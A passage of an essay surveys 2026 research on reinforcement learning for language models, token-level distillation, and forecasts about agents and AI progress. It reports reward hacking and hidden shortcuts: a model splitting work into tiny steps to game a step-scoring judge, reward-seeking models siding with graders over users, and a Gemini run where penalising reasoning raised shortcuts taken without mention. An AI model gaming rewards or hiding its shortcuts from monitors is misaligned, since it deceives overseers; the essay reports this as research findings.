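The measured gains are much smaller. Averaged over eight maths benchmarks, the method scored 35.4% against GRPO's 33.7% on a 4-billion-parameter base model, 38.0% against 36.6% on an 8-billion one, and 44.8% against 42.9% on a 4-billion model with further training. This gap between theorem and experiment makes sense because the exponential penalty applies when almost no attempt succeeds, and these models already solved many of their problems. The team's earlier test is more relevant to that harder case. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model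 failed 32 times in a row but then succeeded at least once when it continued from one of its own good prefixes. Each prefix got 32 new tries, though, so the extra attempts may explain some of those successes.

The model learned to game even this limited judge. The training program recognised steps by labels such as "Step 1" and "Step 2", and the model learned to split its work into many tiny steps so that more text came before the first error. The team stopped this by withholding the reward from the last part of each prefix. A simpler method, which averaged the judge's step scores into the final reward, did worse than GRPO on all three models. The evidence favours using a judge sparingly, for a question with a definite answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each step, which is possible only where steps have a form that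 a program can check.

### How much of the dense signal matters

According to *DIAL-OPD* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026), on-policy distillation had become a standard part of training by October 2026. By then, several groups had begun to ask what effect its token scores had.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, looked at the tokens of the student's final answer, which a program can check for correctness. A 4-billion-parameter teacher gave these tokens an advantage with the wrong sign in 30.6% of cases, penalising correct answers or rewarding incorrect ones. A 235-billion-parameter teacher did so in 50.6% of cases, because it penalised nearly every answer, right or wrong.

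Some of these wrong signs are not really errors. As the frying-pan example shows, a good teacher can predict a wrong answer after wrong reasoning, and the useful penalty comes earlier, on the reasoning. That doesn't explain why the largest teacher penalised 97.8% of the correct answers. Yet students improved equally fast whether they trained only on the rollouts with wrong signs, only on the others, or on both.

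Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher. They gave a fixed advantage of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability, and accuracy rose about as much as with the teacher. Making the penalty larger where the student was more uncertain raised accuracy further, to 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 35.1% for distillation. A fixed penalty contains no information about mathematics, so the student must already have had the mathematical ability.

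Much of the gain may well have come from the model going back to reasoning at length. Ding and Zhang had switched off its "thinking mode", and its answers grew to about 12,000 tokens during training. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* reports that the same model scores 51.5% on that competition with thinking mode on, before any extra training.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, kept the teacher but trained on very few of its scores. These are the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a 30-billion teacher, averaged over three maths competitions:

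| Tokens used from each rollout | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8.7 |
| One, chosen at random | 15.6 |
| 0.1%, chosen at random | 25.6 |
| The two with the highest and lowest advantages | 28.9 |
| About 0.1%, with the most extreme advantages | 30.1 |
| All | 27.5 |

When tokens are chosen at random, using more of them helps, but the returns diminish quickly, and three or four per rollout give 90% of the gain from thousands. A few well-chosen tokens work better than all of them. Across nine teacher-student pairs, the best sparse version won in seven and tied in two, although picking the best of six versions after seeing the results biases the comparison in favor of sparse feedback.

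These experiments undermine the idea that more token scores mean proportionally more learning, as a count of bits per rollout might suggest. But they don't show that a single final score is enough. Finding the most extreme tokens requires the teacher's score for every token, so the supervision is still dense even though the update is sparse. And GRPO didn't improve the model at all when the team made it this sparse.

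The scores may also fail to locate mistakes. The team inspected the most heavily penalised tokens and found that most were correct but not what the teacher would have written. Only a small fraction were errors, such as giving the least common multiple of 15 and 16 as 272 instead of 240.

Part of the trouble is that the advantage depends only on the ratio between the teacher's and student's probabilities. An advantage of +2.3 can mean that the teacher gives a token 80% and the student 8%, or that they give it 0.1% and 0.01%. The second case provides almost no information about good reasoning. When *DIAL-OPD* trained on the 10% of tokens with the largest advantages, tokens to which both models gave very low probabilities made up a fifth of the selection but half of the total signal. Replacing them raised accuracy on a maths benchmark from 25.6% to 38.4%.

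In the same paper, a 0.6-billion-parameter student scored 38.4% after training on a random 80% of tokens but only 30.2% after training on all of them. Dropping tokens at random doesn't change the mix of good and bad ones, so better selection can't explain the gap. The paper attributes it to the small student's limited capacity, and a 4-billion-parameter student showed little difference.

Choosing tokens well is hard. *TIP* (2026) trained on half the tokens, chosen mainly where the student was uncertain, and matched or improved on training with all of them. But *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (2026) found that uncertainty and teacher–student disagreement are weak guides to whether a teacher's preference can be trusted, at least in self-distillation. Nearly all of these experiments used small Qwen models on maths problems, where the student often has the ability already and needs only a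 little guidance to use it. A student that lacks the knowledge might need far more of the teacher's signal.

### Safety

Both kinds of feedback can teach a model the wrong lesson. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and later versions sided more with the grader. A mathematical account of how such traits spread, in van der Weij and colleagues' *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Scoring the reasoning as well as the result can also backfire. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*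 (2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, which rules out one of the most direct forms of process supervision.

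## What the critique implied for agents and forecasts, and what followed

Karpathy's doubts about reinforcement learning were part of a wider forecast. Some in the industry had called 2025 the year of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out whole tasks by themselves, but he told Patel that it would be the decade of agents. He compared agents to employees or interns and asked when people would prefer to give the work to an agent. In October 2025 he said agents "just don't work" yet, and that making them work would take about ten years.

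### Where the ten years came from

Karpathy said agents weren't intelligent enough, coped poorly with anything other than text, and couldn't use a computer properly. They also lacked continual learning, so a user couldn't correct one once and expect it to remember. When Patel asked why solving these problems would take ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy cited about 15 years of watching predictions in the field turn out right or wrong. He said the problems looked difficult but tractable, and that on average "it just feels like a decade to me".

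Karpathy had recently found another gap while writing nanochat, a simple ChatGPT clone of about 8,000 lines that people can learn from. The work took over a month, and coding agents were little help. Training on eight GPUs means combining the corrections that each one calculates. Karpathy had written his own code for this instead of using the standard component, and the models kept trying to put the standard one back. He concluded that they were weak at code nobody had written before. This was part of why his timelines were longer than other people's, since the fastest forecasts rely on AI automating AI research, which needs that kind of code.

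An earlier experiment also supported Karpathy's view. He had rebuilt a 1989 network by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and found that 33 years of better algorithms halved its error, but reducing the error further took ten times the data and much longer training. He concluded that everything has to improve together.

### Whether the straw argument yields a decade

Of these gaps, the critique applies most directly to computer use, because the tasks are long. It has little to do with images or sound. Scoring every step in training also wouldn't stop a model from forgetting a correction when the conversation ends.

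Karpathy thought the field needed three to five more algorithm updates, which connects the critique to his ten-year forecast. He also said in the interview that fine-tuning by imitation took up two to three years before reinforcement learning arrived, which gives a rough rate for such updates. At that rate, three to five updates would take 6 to 15 years if they came one after another. Ten years is near the middle of that range, but Karpathy didn't derive his forecast this way, and the estimate would be too long if researchers found two updates at once or began finding them faster.

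Ord's millionfold estimate offers another way to reach a ten-year forecast. If one more gain of the kind pretraining used to deliver takes a million times the compute, the delay depends on how fast labs can add compute. A millionfold increase takes 6 years if compute grows tenfold each year, 10 years if it quadruples, and 20 if it doubles. So the straw argument can produce a ten-year forecast, but only by assuming that the method never improves and taking a growth rate from elsewhere. Nobody knows how many gains of that size separate a 2025 agent from one worth hiring.

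One part of the interview does suggest years of work. Karpathy hoped that models would learn to review their own attempts and train on the result, which is the natural replacement for the single score. But he warned that text from a model is "silently collapsed", meaning far less varied than it looks. He said that ChatGPT has about three jokes, and that a model reflecting on the same book chapter ten times produces nearly the same thoughts each time. Training on too much of this text makes the model worse, and that problem was also unsolved.

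### Two replies in late 2025

thezvi, whose name is Zvi Mowshowitz, thought a decade "seems like an eternity" for agents. He found it less odd as a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Karpathy defines as AI that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. In his view, missing context and trouble with particular tasks held agents back more than a lack of intelligence did, and much of that would yield quickly to effort. Continual learning didn't strike him as a separate obstacle, because in theory a system can keep everything it has learned in the text the model sees while it works.

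He objected mainly to Karpathy's expectation that the next ten years would bring roughly as much change as the last ten, because investment had grown enormously and AI was already speeding up AI research. He had less to offer on reinforcement learning itself. He wrote that building something like human review "seems super doable", but he presumed that researchers had already tried his next ten ideas for fixing LLM judges and failed. He also accepted the nanochat story as evidence for longer timelines.

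Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, found it confusing that some people expected AGI soon and were also enthusiastic about reinforcement learning. A supply chain of companies was building environments in which models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

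His best example came from a dinner where a biologist said her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem for deep learning. Patel argued that employers value people because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each small task like this one, which varies with each lab's slides.

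This complaint is different from the straw critique, but both apply to on-the-job learning. Like a new employee, an agent that learns at work can't attempt the same task a hundred times and wait for three successes, so it has to learn much more from each attempt than one score provides.

Patel also considered the reply that labs only need reinforcement learning to build an automated AI researcher, which would then solve the learning problem. He found this very implausible, since the researcher would lack learning abilities that children have. He also argued that labs must expect weak generalization, because they teach models PowerPoint, which isn't needed to automate AI research. That inference is shaky, since labs may teach PowerPoint simply to serve customers who will pay for slides. Patel expected AGI "in the next decade or two" and thought human-level continual learning might take another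 5 to 10 years.

### Coding agents start to work

One of the gaps narrowed within months. Early in 2026 Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December" but now did. In April he credited gains of this kind to verifiable rewards, which he had already praised in his year-end review. In May he joined Anthropic's pretraining team. None of this amounts to a retraction of his ten-year estimate, which was for agents good enough to stand in for an employee at any kind of work. A coding agent can be very useful even if it doesn't remember what its user told it last week.

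How much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning? Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supplied some of the best evidence. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. Models with the same loss but different abilities therefore owe the difference to something after pretraining. These are figures for OpenAI's models from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post:

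| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5, which had a larger pretraining run, improved the loss much more but gained only 10 points. Part of o3's lead comes from longer thinking, but reinforcement learning taught it to use the extra time.

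The wider trend is consistent with this. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of AI capability, and that separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's running comment thread, split the trend by company in a late-2026 post. It found that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and that each company sped up only once. The post suggests that both speedups mark the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached the two companies at different times.

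If that is right, a method that Karpathy called stupid doubled the pace of progress at two leading labs. But these figures measure the labs' gains without accounting for their spending. A company can get a great deal of supervision from outcome-based reinforcement learning if it pays for enough training, and neither Karpathy nor Ord had denied that.

### Pretraining speeds up as well

From early 2026 the evidence is harder to interpret, because pretraining improved too. Pachocki (2026) published the loss of OpenAI's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156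 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Loss here is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives each correct next token. A typical probability (the geometric mean) therefore grew by about 2% of its value each year before the break and by about 17% after it. The exact ratio between these rates depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

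Better agents in 2026 therefore don't prove that reinforcement learning has become efficient. The dates do partly separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the company's gains up to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. The change that Karpathy dated to December came just before OpenAI's pretraining began to improve faster, so faster pretraining can't explain it at OpenAI. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, so for Claude the two causes overlap even then.

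They also help each other, since a better base model passes more often, which makes each result more informative. Raising the pass rate on a set of hard tasks from 3% to 20% would increase the average information per result from 0.19 bits to 0.72. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it. Pachocki goes further, arguing that the field's various methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. The o3 figures don't fit that view well unless most of what o3 can do was already present but unused in its base model.

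The break may not mean much. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The fast stretch would then be the company catching up. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text is small.

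Two broad capability indices also show no matching break. In a research note that Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use long outputs as well as in how well they predict text, so scores can rise even if the base model barely changes. Outcome-based training largely rewards using long outputs well.

### Patel changes his mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

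AI's progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Patel also cited METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks had doubled in speed in a year, mostly because of its own use of AI.

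The essay keeps the premise of his December argument, that models lack basic learning capabilities, but drops the assumption that AI research needs those capabilities. In *Thoughts on AI progress* he had thought it absurd that a system without a child's learning ability could automate AI research. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, recorded eleven days after the essay, he said he had spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning capabilities and that this hurts their productivity. He still called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

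His reason is that AI research resembles the part of mathematics where AI is strongest. Mathematicians want new concepts, so they gain little from proving another obscure conjecture unless the proof leads to new concepts. An AI lab, however, mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. It can benefit from a system that persistently tries ideas from neighbouring fields, even if it never invents a theory.

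The analogy is weakest on how long it takes to get a result. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, whereas outside estimates that gw cites put a lab's largest training runs at three to four months. Small experiments take far less time and compute, so the forecast depends a good deal on how often a recipe that works at small scale also works at large scale. An automated researcher that could learn only from full-size runs would face the problem Karpathy described, because it would get only a few results a year.

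### What the record says about breadth

Mathematics also comes closest to testing Ord's prediction that reinforcement learning would produce narrow skills. Patel concedes that progress has been heavily concentrated in areas where results are easy to check, such as finding counterexamples. He quotes a recent essay in which Ord sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Outcome-based training may never suit some of this work. Patel's June 2026 interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson includes a segment on conceptual breakthroughs that can take a century to verify.

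Ord's prediction has held up within mathematics, but the result doesn't favour his explanation over Millidge's simpler one, that reinforcement learning improves what it rewards. Labs reward correct proofs because they can check them, so both explanations lead to the same pattern. The skill also isn't narrow in every sense. According to Patel, models have settled hundreds of important problems, often by connecting ideas from distant fields, and most of the knowledge behind those connections must have come from pretraining.

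Supporters of outcome-based training can note that it took models from school competitions to a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. Critics can reply that it did so where attempts take few resources and a checker can verify the results, so the method's wastefulness did the least harm.

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, five years beyond the decade that began with Karpathy's interview. Erdil's view is compatible with everything AI achieved in 2026, because full automation includes all the work that is slow to check and expensive to repeat.

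Erdil still expects a lot from 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. A game gives a clear result and is very easy to restart. Success with laundry would be more informative, because Patel used it in December 2025 as an example of a chore that companies had to go into a thousand different homes to teach.
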